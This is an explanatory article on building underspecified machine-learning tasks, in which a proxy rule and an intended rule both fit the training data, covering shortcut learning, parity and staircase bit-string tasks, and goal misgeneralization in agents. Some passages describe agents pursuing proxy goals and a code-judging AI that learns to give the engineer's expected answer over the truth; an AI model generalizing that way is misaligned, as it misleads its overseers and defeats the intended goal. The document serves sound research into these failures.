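# Designing underspecified tasks where a proxy goal and the intended goal both fit the training data

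## What an underspecified task is and why researchers build one

An underspecified task is a dataset or training environment in which at least two rules earn the same training score but give different answers on some inputs outside the training data. Researchers build these tasks to study generalization, which is how a trained model behaves on inputs it wasn't trained on. A model can score perfectly in training and still have learned a rule its designers didn't intend. To measure how often this happens and under what conditions, researchers train many neural networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and then test which rule each network learned by using inputs where the rules give different answers.

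### Training in brief

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, the designer supplies training data made up of inputs paired with correct answers, called labels, such as photographs paired with the names of the animals in them. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and a loss near zero means that the network fits the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, repeatedly draws a few examples and changes each weight slightly to reduce the loss on them. Systems that take actions, such as game-playing agents, usually learn from a reward instead of labels, and training increases that reward.

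The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, introduces chance into training. In the experiments on small language networks in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), the seed set both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two training runs with different seeds take different paths and can end at different functions even when both reach the same loss.

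Researchers test a trained network in the standard way by holding back a random part of the data and measuring accuracy on it. This catches a network that has merely memorised its examples. But the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a pattern that works on one set also works on the other. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that no test of this kind can distinguish between two rules that both succeed on such data.

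### Why finite data leave several rules standing

Training data alone give no reason to expect one answer over another on an unseen input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which works by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the training data show the correct answer for m of the inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could still have any of the k answers, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data. For any one unseen input, each possible answer is given by k^(n−m−1) of those functions.

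Their worked example uses whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. In the data, 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict what 0 maps to. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which maps 0 to 0. But f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits just as well, because the added product is zero at exactly the three observed points. f₂ maps 0 to 9.

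Something other than the data must therefore determine how the learner generalises. Researchers call this the learner's inductive bias. McCoy and colleagues give the example of a learner who hears a blue triangle called a "blick". A learner biased towards shape will conclude that the word means "triangle", and one biased towards colour will conclude that it means "blue object".

Ebtekar and colleagues show that it is hard to define simplicity in a way that explains why f₁ wins. f₁ belongs to a small family, the 361 functions of the form ax + b, but f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the functions that begin with x³ − 4x² and leave the last two coefficients open. The second family feels contrived, but the three observations give no basis for calling it that. More generally, one can redescribe any preference among functions as a preference for short descriptions in some suitable language.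 Researchers who build an underspecified task therefore have to measure what is simple for the particular network and training method they use.

### The basic terms, through one example

Suppose someone wants a phone app that tells cows from goats. In all the training photographs, the cows stand on grass and the goats stand on bare rock. The app could label every photograph correctly by looking at the animal or by looking at the ground. The designer wants it to look at the animal, so that is the **intended rule**. Looking at the ground is a **proxy rule**, a different rule that earns the same training score but gives different answers on some inputs outside the training data. Both rules are **training-consistent**, meaning that they fit every training example. For agents that act, the usual terms are intended goal and proxy goal.

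The **agreement rate**, written λ, is the share of training examples on which the two rules give the same answer. Here λ = 1, so the task is fully underspecified. If one photograph in a hundred showed a cow on rock, λ would be 0.99, and a network that classified by the ground alone would get those photographs wrong. Training would then slightly favour the intended rule.

To find out which rule a network learned, the designer needs a **disambiguating test** made up of photographs of cows on rock and goats on grass, all kept out of training. A network that labels these cows "goat" and these goats "cow" is classifying by the ground. If the designer trains 100 networks, each from a different seed, and 83 behave this way, the **selection frequency** of the proxy rule is 0.83. This frequency counts training runs, so testing one network on a thousand photographs still gives evidence about only one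 run.

Some networks may follow neither rule. For example, a network could answer "cow" whenever it detects either a cow or grass, which fits all the training photographs and gives a mixed pattern on the test. Any other rule that fits the training data, including a mixture of the two, is a **third solution**.

The designer decides which rule is the intended one, and the photographs don't show that choice. Geirhos and colleagues say of their own example that a network cannot possibly infer the difference between the intended rule and the proxy from its training data. A network that relies on the ground has not failed at the task as the data define it.

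The word "underspecified" comes from work on accidents of this sort. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, illustrated by a skin-cancer dataset in which doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the lesion's image lacks, in which case the best-scoring predictor has to use it, and one would expect two identically trained models to share the defect. In an underspecified pipeline, a sound predictor scores as well as the flawed ones, and training may or may not return it. D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing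 and prediction from health records. In every area, changes as arbitrary as a new random seed produced models that scored equally well on held-out data but differently on specially designed stress tests. A deliberately built task reproduces this situation with the advantage that the designer knows at least two of the candidate rules beforehand.

### Three questions

Researchers build underspecified tasks to find out which rule a learner ends up with. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. Across three quite different network designs and ten random initialisations, the networks relied overwhelmingly on colour. But if one rule wins every time, researchers who only count wins learn that it is the easier rule, not how much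 easier. A tenfold change in the difficulty of the losing rule might leave the count unchanged. Counts are much more informative when the designer knows the relative simplicity of the two rules and each rule wins some of the time.

Simplicity is the leading candidate for the property that decides which rule a network learns. **Simplicity bias** is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones that fit equally well. Learning simple functions first and learning them instead of complex ones are separate claims that need separate evidence. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) provides evidence about the order of learning. It trained networks on items described by three two-valued features. Most items followed a dominant rule, and the rest were exceptions. Accuracy passed 60% after a median of 48 trials on the rule-following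 items and 144 on the exceptions, and in 5 of 63 networks accuracy on the exceptions never passed 60%. Human learners showed the same order. However, the simple rule did not fit every example, so the result cannot show what happens when a simple and a complex rule fit equally well.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) comes closer to that case. Its networks were Transformers, the design behind current language models, and they learned to classify sequences for which an equal-count rule and a stricter nesting rule both fitted the training data. Many settled on equal counts. Those that reached the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the training data, and only three followed it on every unseen sequence. Early in training, however, most networks tended to answer "false" to the unseen sequences, probably because the "false" training examples were far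 more varied than the "true" ones. The nesting rule also gives "false" for these sequences, so a network can appear for a while to follow that rule for an unrelated reason.

Geirhos and colleagues claim that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". This is true by definition unless researchers measure ease independently of what the network learns. If they do, the claim becomes a real prediction, but "always" looks too strong, because networks of the same design can vary a lot when only the random seed changes. Geirhos and colleagues also stress that ease depends on the combination of architecture, training data, loss and optimiser, so a rule that is easy in one setup may be hard in another.

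Researchers can use an underspecified task to test whether SGD learns the proxy, the rule that misgeneralizes, more or less often than random sampling of weights would. The **sampling baseline** is how often each rule appears among randomly drawn weights that fit the training data. Some arguments about which goals training produces start from the number of goals that would fit the training signal and infer that training will probably produce an unintended one. This inference assumes that SGD finds rules roughly in proportion to how much of the weight space they occupy. If SGD favours or avoids proxies beyond that proportion, the argument needs a correction, whose size researchers can measure with an underspecified task.

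### Where the idea came from

The oldest source of this idea is linguistics. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky argued that children's language input is too limited to explain the grammar they acquire. This is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lays out its steps. A learner must find the correct generalization among many hypotheses, and the available input fails to rule out most of the incorrect ones. Learners reliably find the correct one anyway, and it is not obvious how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this. The argument concludes that learners must have built-in biases specific to language.

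The standard example is the English yes/no question. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?", a child could move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the first produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that sentences that would distinguish the rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, and their own count gives 0.22%. Children still follow the main-clause rule consistently by about age four and a half.

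Researchers can test this argument with neural networks because they can control everything a network reads. McCoy (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and have no built-in restriction to hierarchical rules, and found that some designs tended to learn the main-clause rule anyway. The larger study by McCoy and colleagues kept every disambiguating question out of training and trained each design with 100 random seeds. Small changes in design reversed the usual outcome, and in some cases changing only the seed did too. In one design, the share of test questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across networks. Only networks that received each sentence's correct tree structure followed the hierarchical rule on both of the study's tasks, so the results did not rule out Chomsky's view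 that structure has to come from the learner. Yang and colleagues have since found above-chance generalization on several such phenomena after 10 million words of child-scale text, though their networks gained less from additional input than children do. The dispute over innateness continues, but researchers now use the experimental design to study other questions as well.

Scimeca and colleagues named their image task after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test by David Grant and Esta Berg. As *Cognitive network reconstruction in individuals who use opioids* describes the test, a person matches 64 cards to four reference cards without knowing the sorting rule. A card with three red stars could be matched by colour, form or number. The examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect", and normally changes the rule without warning after ten correct answers in a row. A person can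 work out the rule from this feedback, but the image task removes it. Every candidate rule fits the whole training set, so the network's own bias determines which one it learns.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped various machine learning failures under the name **shortcut learning**. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. Image classifiers that recognised cows on grassland missed them on beaches. A pneumonia detector learned to identify which hospital took an X-ray, partly from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Animals can learn shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, for example, were actually smelling the paint.

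Their demonstration was a small underspecified task. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fitted the data: classifying by the object's shape, by its location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network learned location, and did no better than random guessing when the objects moved. The design of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with the same small filters everywhere, would have prevented them from taking that shortcut. The demonstration showed that the problem exists, but a single result from one kind of network does not show how strongly training favours location or what would make it favour another rule.

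The most recent strand of research concerns agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes goal misgeneralization as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. The term usually has a narrower meaning, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, like the game agent that ran to the coin's old location after researchers had moved the coin. The report distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the developer or user gives the system a goal that is a poor stand-in for the one they have in mind. In an underspecified task, the reward is right on every training episode, but the agent may still learn the proxy goal.

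### The order of work

Researchers first choose two rules that agree on all the training data and disagree clearly elsewhere. They then build the task from bit strings, images, text or a simulated environment, preferably with a setting that makes one rule harder to learn without making it less accurate on the training data. They measure how simple each rule is for the learner and use this setting to adjust the task until networks don't learn the same rule every time. Before the main experiment, they check for hidden differences, such as the uneven variety of examples that made networks appear to follow the nesting rule. They then train many networks, count how many learn the intended rule, the proxy or a third solution, and compare those frequencies with the sampling baseline.

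## Choosing two rules that the training data cannot tell apart

### A task with sixteen inputs

A task with sixteen possible inputs is small enough to check by hand. Each input has four bits, x₁ to x₄, and each bit is either +1 or −1, as is the answer. The proxy rule copies x₁ and ignores the other bits. The intended rule is the product x₂·x₃·x₄, which is +1 when an even number of these three bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. Reversing any one of the three bits reverses the product, so someone who sees only two of them can do no better than guess.

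The two rules agree on 8 of the 16 inputs, which form the training set. They give opposite answers on the other 8, so those inputs test which rule the model learned.

| Set | x₁ | x₂ x₃ x₄ | Proxy | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | + | +++, +−−, −+−, −−+ | +1 | +1 |
| Training | − | −−−, −++, +−+, ++− | −1 | −1 |
| Test | + | −−−, −++, +−+, ++− | +1 | −1 |
| Test | − | +++, +−−, −+−, −−+ | −1 | +1 |

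The counting argument of Ebtekar and colleagues gives 2⁸ = 256 functions that fit these 8 training examples, and only two of them are the designer's intended rule and its proxy. Trained networks are rarely perfect, so suppose a function is "close" to a rule if it makes at most one error on the 8 test inputs. Nine functions are close to the proxy: one matches it on all 8 inputs, and 8 differ from it on exactly one. Likewise, 9 are close to the intended rule. No function is close to both, because the two rules give opposite answers on every test input. The remaining 238 are close to neither. Allowing two errors would change the counts to 37, 37 and 182.

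A learner that picked uniformly among the 256 functions would end close to the proxy 3.5% of the time and close to neither rule 93% of the time. If 60 of 100 networks ended close to x₁, something about the learner must have favoured x₁. The sampling baseline differs from these uniform rates because some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others.

Some of the 238 are quite natural. One is a vote in which x₁ counts twice and each of the other three bits counts once. A single artificial neuron, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, can compute this vote. It gets all 8 training inputs right. On the test it agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs, since the other bits outvote x₁ only when all three oppose it. By the one-error standard this is a third solution, although someone glancing at its score could mistake it for a slightly faulty version of the proxy.

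### What the pair has to satisfy

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a 2020 paper on why networks rely on misleading features, lists constraints that its tasks must meet. Each constraint rules out a less fundamental explanation of the failure to generalize. The same approach works for choosing a pair of rules.

Both rules must fit every training example. The 2020 paper requires the intended feature alone to predict the label perfectly, and calls this arguably its most important constraint. Otherwise the proxy may supply information that the intended feature lacks, like the doctors' ink marks in the skin-cancer images, and the researcher could learn nothing about a network's bias from its reliance on the proxy.

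The rules must also disagree clearly on inputs outside the training set, and on enough of them. With a single test input, every network would appear to follow one rule or the other. With 8 inputs, a network that guessed at random would match either rule with at most one error only 7% of the time.

The test is more informative when there are more than two possible answers. Scimeca and colleagues give the example of a small blue triangle, shown to a network for which size, shape and colour had all predicted the label in training. The triangle belongs to class 1 by size, class 2 by shape and class 3 by colour, so one answer shows which cue the network used. When two rules disagree in a task with only two classes, every answer fits one of them, and a network that answers at random looks like an even mixture of the two. With at least three classes, a network can give an answer that fits neither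 rule.

Scimeca and colleagues measure how often a network's output matches each cue, over all combinations of cue values. They prove that a network that follows one cue perfectly scores 1/L on every other cue, where L is the number of classes. In the four-bit task L is 2, so a network that always copies x₁ scores 100% on the proxy and 50% on the intended rule over all 16 inputs. It matches the intended rule only on the training inputs, where the two rules agree.

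Each rule has to be learnable by itself, because otherwise a network's failure to learn it is uninformative. The single neuron from the voting example can copy x₁, but no choice of weights lets it compute x₂·x₃·x₄. If a hundred such neurons were trained separately, none would learn the intended rule, but only because none could represent it. The designer can check that both rules are learnable by labelling all the inputs, including the test inputs, according to one rule at a time and training separate networks on each version. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks this way to obtain solutions based on the cues that networks didn't use after ordinary training. They used the same full set of images to train networks on the cues that were normally used, so that neither kind of solution was trained on more data.

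Balanced labels matter because a network can otherwise do well by always giving the most common answer. If 7 of the 8 training labels were +1, a network that always answered +1 would be right 87.5% of the time. On the test, its answers would better match whichever rule gave +1 more often. In the table, half the training labels are +1, and each rule gives +1 on half the test inputs. Scimeca and colleagues gave every cue the same number of categories, discarding the surplus ones, and divided continuous features such as age into intervals that kept the classes balanced. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) includes part of this in its definition of a relevant feature, which must take exactly as many values as there are classes. In its coloured digits, for instance, the colour is red or green and the digit is either below five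 or not.

Cues that neither rule is supposed to use need balancing too. In the four-bit training set, x₂ is +1 in half the examples with each label, so x₂ alone gives no information about the label, and the same is true of x₃ and x₄. Of the 16 rules that multiply some selection of the four bits, only x₁ and x₂·x₃·x₄ fit the training data. With an uneven sample of the 8 inputs, another rule could easily have fit as well.

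Even so, the designer needs a way to recognise when a network has learned some third rule, because a low score on the intended rule does not show that it learned the proxy. Li and colleagues prove that any network that gets some answers right and some wrong has at least one shortcut, as they define the term, but it need not be the one the designer built in. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiments with photographs of faces, age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label, and the networks classified the training combinations perfectly, but none of the three cues sufficiently explained that performance. The researchers suspected that the networks were using a cue nobody had labelled.

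For agents, the simplest precaution is to record failure as a separate outcome. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape in a maze, then placed them in mazes with two objects. They recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. If they had recorded only which object the agent reached more often, an agent that mostly wandered could have seemed to prefer one of them.

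### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Both rules in the four-bit task are right on all 8 training inputs, but SGD lowers a loss that also depends on how strongly the network gives its answers. A typical network for a two-class task outputs a number whose sign is the answer. Multiplying this number by the correct label (+1 or −1) gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. A standard loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is about 0.31 at a margin of 1 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5.

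Suppose that one network copies x₁ with outputs of +5 and −5, and another computes the product with outputs of +1 and −1. Both have perfect accuracy, but the first has a loss about 47 times lower. The second could reach the same loss with larger weights, since either rule can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. If the proxy needs less weight growth to reach a low loss, training may favour it for a reason that accuracy doesn't show. A careful designer therefore compares the losses that networks reach on each rule separately, with the same amount of training and similar weight sizes.

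Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a linear model can depend on a shortcut even when the correct feature alone could take the loss to zero, because using the shortcut gives larger margins for weights of the same size.

The same issue arises with agents' rewards. Brown and Young's agents lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach the goal. With such a penalty, two policies that always succeed can still earn different rewards if one takes a longer route. Matching the success rates of two goals does not remove that difference.

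### Two goals that share their optimal policies

A rule assigns one answer to each input, but an agent can often serve the same goal in several ways. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity between goals in a way that allows for this. It represents a goal by a utility function, which scores each outcome. A policy specifies what the agent does given what it observes, and is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score. The training situations form a set S, where each situation is a probability distribution over the conditions the agent may face.

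Let U be the utility function the designer uses in training and Ũ a different one. Friedl and colleagues call the training environment **ambiguous** between them if U and Ũ have exactly the same optimal policies in every situation in S. Ũ **substantially diverges** from U if, in some possible situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. For an agent, two utility functions that meet both conditions correspond to two rules that agree on all the training data and clearly disagree elsewhere.

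One example is an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer labels every piece of training code correctly, predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say both fit the training data perfectly. The two rules give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove from these definitions that training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. Because the environment is ambiguous, an agent whose policy is optimal for Ũ in every possible situation is also optimal for U throughout S, so no agent can score higher in training. They assume that the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, so it may return this one. Because Ũ diverges from U, there is a new situation in which this agent pursues Ũ perfectly but does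 very badly by the designer's standard.

The proof shows only that the bad outcome may occur, without giving its probability. It assumes a training method that does not favor any of the agents with optimal training scores over the others. A real training method has biases, which might make agents that lead to this outcome common or very rare.

The definition also doesn't put a number on "very suboptimal". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes a similar gap in earlier work on goal misgeneralization, which had formally defined goal-directed behaviour but not what counts as low reward. Someone building a task has to choose a threshold before looking at the results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) includes a threshold, C, which the researcher sets. Under its definition, a level (one layout of an environment)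 distinguishes the goals if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal.

They also require less agreement in training than Friedl and colleagues do. They count a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose a room has two exits at equal distances, the true goal is to leave by either, and the proxy goal is to leave by the left one. An agent that always goes left still earns full reward under the true goal, so training never discourages the proxy. But going right is optimal only for the true goal, so the room is not ambiguous under Friedl and colleagues' stricter definition. The stricter definition is safer for a counting experiment, because otherwise more policies can earn a perfect score under one goal than under the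 other.

### Full agreement or a few exceptions

Setting the agreement rate λ to exactly 1 or slightly below it changes what the experiment measures. At λ = 1, only the learner's bias determines which rule it learns. Below 1, the intended rule fits the training data better, and the outcome depends heavily on how quickly the network learns each rule, how many examples that contradict the proxy it sees, and how long it trains.

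A training example that contradicts the proxy rules out the exact proxy, but not every function close to it. Adding one test input to the four-bit training set, with the intended rule's label, makes λ 8/9 and leaves 128 of the 256 functions. On the 7 inputs still outside training, 8 of these functions are within one error of the intended rule, 8 are within one error of the proxy, and 112 are close to neither. The function "copy x₁, except on this one input" fits the whole training set, so whether the network learns it or the intended product rule still depends on the learner's bias.

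Puli and colleagues observed much the same thing in a linear model. The shortcut predicted the label correctly on 90% of their training data, and the correct feature did so on all of it. The model reached 100% training accuracy, with a loss of around a billionth, by relying on the shortcut for most examples and using random noise in the inputs to fit the exceptions. When they reversed the relation between the shortcut and the label, accuracy fell below 40%. So perfect accuracy on training data with λ below 1 doesn't show that a model has learned the intended rule.

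For agents, the share of distinguishing levels, α, corresponds to 1 − λ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if rewards are scaled so that the total return on each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere has an average loss of at most α. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others. Training that stops at any policy within ε of the best possible return can therefore stop at this agent's policy whenever α ≤ ε. In their maze experiments, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until the share of distinguishing levels reached roughly 1% to 10%, depending on the task.

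Exceptions can also favour the proxy. If the engineer in the code example made predictable mistakes during training, some labels would match the engineer's opinion rather than the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every agent that is optimal in training would then give the engineer's answers. When λ is close to 1, a few systematic labelling errors could therefore outweigh the designer's deliberate exceptions.

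When λ is very close to 1, fixing the number of contradicting examples is better than drawing them at random. With λ = 0.999 and 1,000 training examples, a randomly drawn training set contains one contradicting example on average, but about 37% of such sets contain none. Runs on those sets are fully underspecified, and pooling them with the others would mix two different experiments.

Full agreement between the two rules works well for studying the learner's bias, because the data contain no evidence against the rule the learner favors. Researchers who want to study how much evidence it takes to overcome that bias can use an agreement rate below 1. This also resembles many practical cases, in which the data contain a few counterexamples that may or may not affect what the model learns.

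### Which rule to call intended

As with the cow photographs, nothing in the four-bit training set shows which rule the designer wanted. Li and colleagues define a shortcut in a way that explicitly depends on the designer's choice. They compare two features using pairs of inputs that differ in one feature but match in the other. The training set contains no such pairs, because x₁ and the product always change together in it. Suppose the product is the correct rule and a network copies x₁ instead. When two inputs have the same product but different values of x₁, the network gives them different answers even though their correct labels are the same. It also gives the same answer to inputs that share x₁ but have different products, and so different correct labels. Li and colleagues' measure of shortcut bias, which runs from 0 to 1, is 1 for this network. If the designer declares x₁ to be the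 correct rule, the measure falls to 0 without any change in the network.

Suppose that 90 of 100 networks learn x₁ and the other 10 learn the product. The selection frequency of the proxy is 0.90 if the product is the intended rule, but 0.10 if x₁ is. The count therefore supports a claim about copying one bit versus multiplying three. A claim that training favours proxies needs evidence both from tasks where x₁ is the proxy and from tasks where the product is.

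The designer should therefore add a second condition in which the two rules swap roles. At λ = 1 the training sets in the two conditions are identical, so the same seeds should produce the same networks. If they don't, information about the intended rule has leaked in from outside the training set. This commonly happens because the researcher decides when to stop training, or which settings to use, by checking accuracy on inputs labelled with the intended rule.

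When the two rules disagree on some training examples, swapping which rule is intended and which is the proxy changes the data, because those examples now follow the other rule. The designer then has to train a new set of networks. Suppose that 1% of the examples contradict the proxy in both conditions, and that 40 networks in 100 learn the intended rule when it is the product, compared with 98 in 100 when it is x₁. The number of contradicting examples cannot explain the gap, because it is the same in both conditions. The most likely explanation is that the product is harder to learn. A researcher who ran only the first condition might have reported that counterexamples in 1% of the data are too few to correct a proxy, when the result applied only to a proxy much easier to learn than the intended rule.

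## Building bit-string tasks with adjustable complexity

In the four-bit task, the intended rule multiplies three bits and the proxy copies one. Multiplying more bits makes the intended rule harder to learn but no less accurate, so changing the number of bits adjusts the rule's complexity. Parities and staircases are two families of rules with adjustable complexity.

### Parities and staircases

A parity of degree d is the product of d bits, each +1 or −1. A staircase of degree d is a sum of products that grow by one bit at a time: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to the product of all d bits. To turn this sum into a two-class label, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, take its sign and count a sum of zero as +1. At degree 3 the two rules give these labels:

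| Inputs (x₁ x₂ x₃) | Parity label | Staircase label |
|---|---|---|
| +++, +−−, −−+ | +1 | +1 |
| ++− | −1 | +1 |
| −+− | +1 | −1 |
| +−+, −++, −−− | −1 | −1 |

For the input ++−, the staircase's three terms are +1, +1 and −1. They add up to +1, so the staircase label is +1, although the product of the three bits is −1.

As in the four-bit task, a learner that uses only some of the parity's bits does no better than chance. On the staircase, predicting from x₁ alone gets 6 of the 8 labels right.

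This matters because a gradient shows only how a small change in the current weights would alter the loss. With a staircase, putting some weight on x₁ lowers the loss immediately. Once the network uses x₁, it needs only one more bit to learn the term x₁x₂, and the loss falls in a series of steps. A parity has no such steps, so the gradient contains very little information about which bits matter. Citing earlier theory by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues state that the computation needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, but only polynomially for a staircase.

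They also calculate how weak the parity's signal is at the start of training by comparing the gradients on the weights of a relevant bit and an irrelevant bit in a two-layer network. For a parity of degree d, the gap between these gradients is ½(ξ_{d−1} − ξ_{d+1}), where ξ_k measures how strongly a majority vote over all n input bits correlates with the product of k of them. The formula involves a majority vote because a neuron with equal starting weights switches on when most of the bits are +1. The size of ξ_k shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2). For a 21-bit input, the formula implies that the gap for a two-bit parity is 17 times that for a four-bit parity and 85 times that for a six-bit parity.

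Staircases produce balanced labels at odd degrees, but even degrees have a minor defect because ties are possible and all count as +1. At degree 14, which Qiu and colleagues used for the intended rule in some experiments, about 60% of inputs are labeled +1.

### Putting the two rules on separate bits

Qiu and colleagues divide each input into three groups of bits. The intended rule, which they call the core feature, depends on c bits. The proxy, or spurious feature, depends on s other bits, and the remaining u bits are irrelevant. The label always matches the output of the intended rule. The irrelevant bits let the designer change the proxy without changing the length of the input. In the parity experiments that varied the proxy's degree, the input length stayed at 20 bits, so the intended rule on its own was equally hard to learn in every condition.

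With probability λ, the agreement rate, the program picks at random from all the strings on which the two rules agree, and otherwise from those on which they disagree. At λ = 0.5 the rules are unrelated, and at λ = 1 the task is fully underspecified. This is easy to program for parities. The program draws a random string and flips one of the proxy's bits if the rules disagree when they should agree.

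When both rules are parities, this procedure also rules out many accidental cues. The product of the intended rule's bits has a correlation of 1 with the label, and the product of the proxy's bits has a correlation of 2λ − 1. Qiu and colleagues prove that the product of any other set of bits has a correlation of zero. In a finite sample, these other products will still have small correlations with the label, but only by chance.

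They measure reliance with the core correlation, which is the average product of the intended rule's answer and the network's answer over uniformly random strings. It is 1 if the two answers always match and 0 if they are unrelated. A value of 0.95 means they match on 97.5% of strings. A network that follows the proxy exactly has a core correlation of 0, because the proxy and the intended rule disagree on half of all strings.

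A second measure, the decoded correlation, shows whether a network represents a rule internally even if its answers don't follow it. The researcher freezes all layers except the last, refits that layer to predict the rule's answers on balanced data, and measures the correlation again.

### How a proxy delays the intended rule

Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons with SGD. Every batch contained fresh examples, so the networks could not succeed by memorising. They counted how many epochs (here, blocks of 10,000 examples) a network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95, and repeated each setting 30 times in the main comparisons. They used the count at λ = 0.5 as a baseline.

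Networks learned the intended rule more slowly when a proxy was present, and simpler proxies slowed learning more. Even a proxy almost as complex as the intended rule caused a substantial delay. The agreement rate made little difference up to about 0.8, but training time rose sharply beyond that. At λ = 0.99, the networks still eventually learned the intended rule perfectly.

The first gradients explain part of this. In the formula for the gap, the factor ½ becomes λ − ½ for the proxy. So with 21 input bits, a four-bit proxy starts with a stronger signal than a six-bit intended rule only if λ is above 0.6.

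Another part of the explanation is that once some of the network has learned the proxy, most examples have a low loss and contribute little to the gradient. Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient towards the intended rule shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.96 at λ = 0.6, 0.64 at 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. A simpler proxy causes a longer delay because the network learns it sooner, so the gradient shrinks earlier.

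At λ = 1 the factor is zero. A network never reaches that point, because that would require infinite confidence in the proxy, but the gradient towards the intended rule fades as its confidence grows. A head start that only causes a delay at λ = 0.99 could therefore decide the outcome at λ = 1.

With limited data, models often failed to learn the core feature, rather than just learning it late, even when the two features disagreed on some examples. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many parity runs ended with a low core correlation, and the result depended heavily on the random initial weights. Staircase runs were much more consistent. An experiment that counts how often each outcome occurs needs some variation between seeds, so parities may suit it better.

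In experiments with a four-bit proxy and a ten-bit intended rule, the decoded correlation for the proxy stayed high at high λ long after the network's answers had come to follow the intended rule, even with a penalty on large weights. But at λ = 0.6, the proxy faded over time. Individual neurons had specialised, some with large weights on the proxy's bits and others with large weights on the intended rule's bits, and almost all the proxy neurons stayed as they were. A network can thus pass a disambiguating test while still representing the proxy in a form that a new last layer could use.

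Networks learned a parity proxy long before the intended parity, but they learned the proxy and intended staircases at the same time. Several methods for removing shortcuts stop training early, assume that the network has learned only the proxy so far, and use its behaviour to guess which examples contradict the proxy. This worked well on parities. On staircases, the overlap between the guessed examples and those that did contradict the proxy stayed below 0.5, as a share of all the examples in either group. Testing only on parities would have made these methods seem more effective than they are.

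To use this construction for a count, the designer sets λ to 1 and chooses the two degrees. If the degrees are equal, each rule should win equally often over many seeds, because swapping the two groups of bits makes no difference on average in a fully connected network with independently drawn initial weights. If one rule wins clearly more often, there is a mistake in the program or the data. The designer can then raise the degree of one rule and see how fast the count shifts. It may shift abruptly, because degrees are whole numbers and a small increase can make the first gradient several times weaker.

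### Adam and SGD on the same task

Adam, a widely used alternative to plain SGD, divides the running average of each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size, so weights with small but steady gradients can move about as fast as weights with large ones. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with SGD on Qiu and colleagues' task, using three-layer networks and 50-bit inputs. The intended rule was a staircase of degree 8, the proxy was a single bit, and λ was 0.9.

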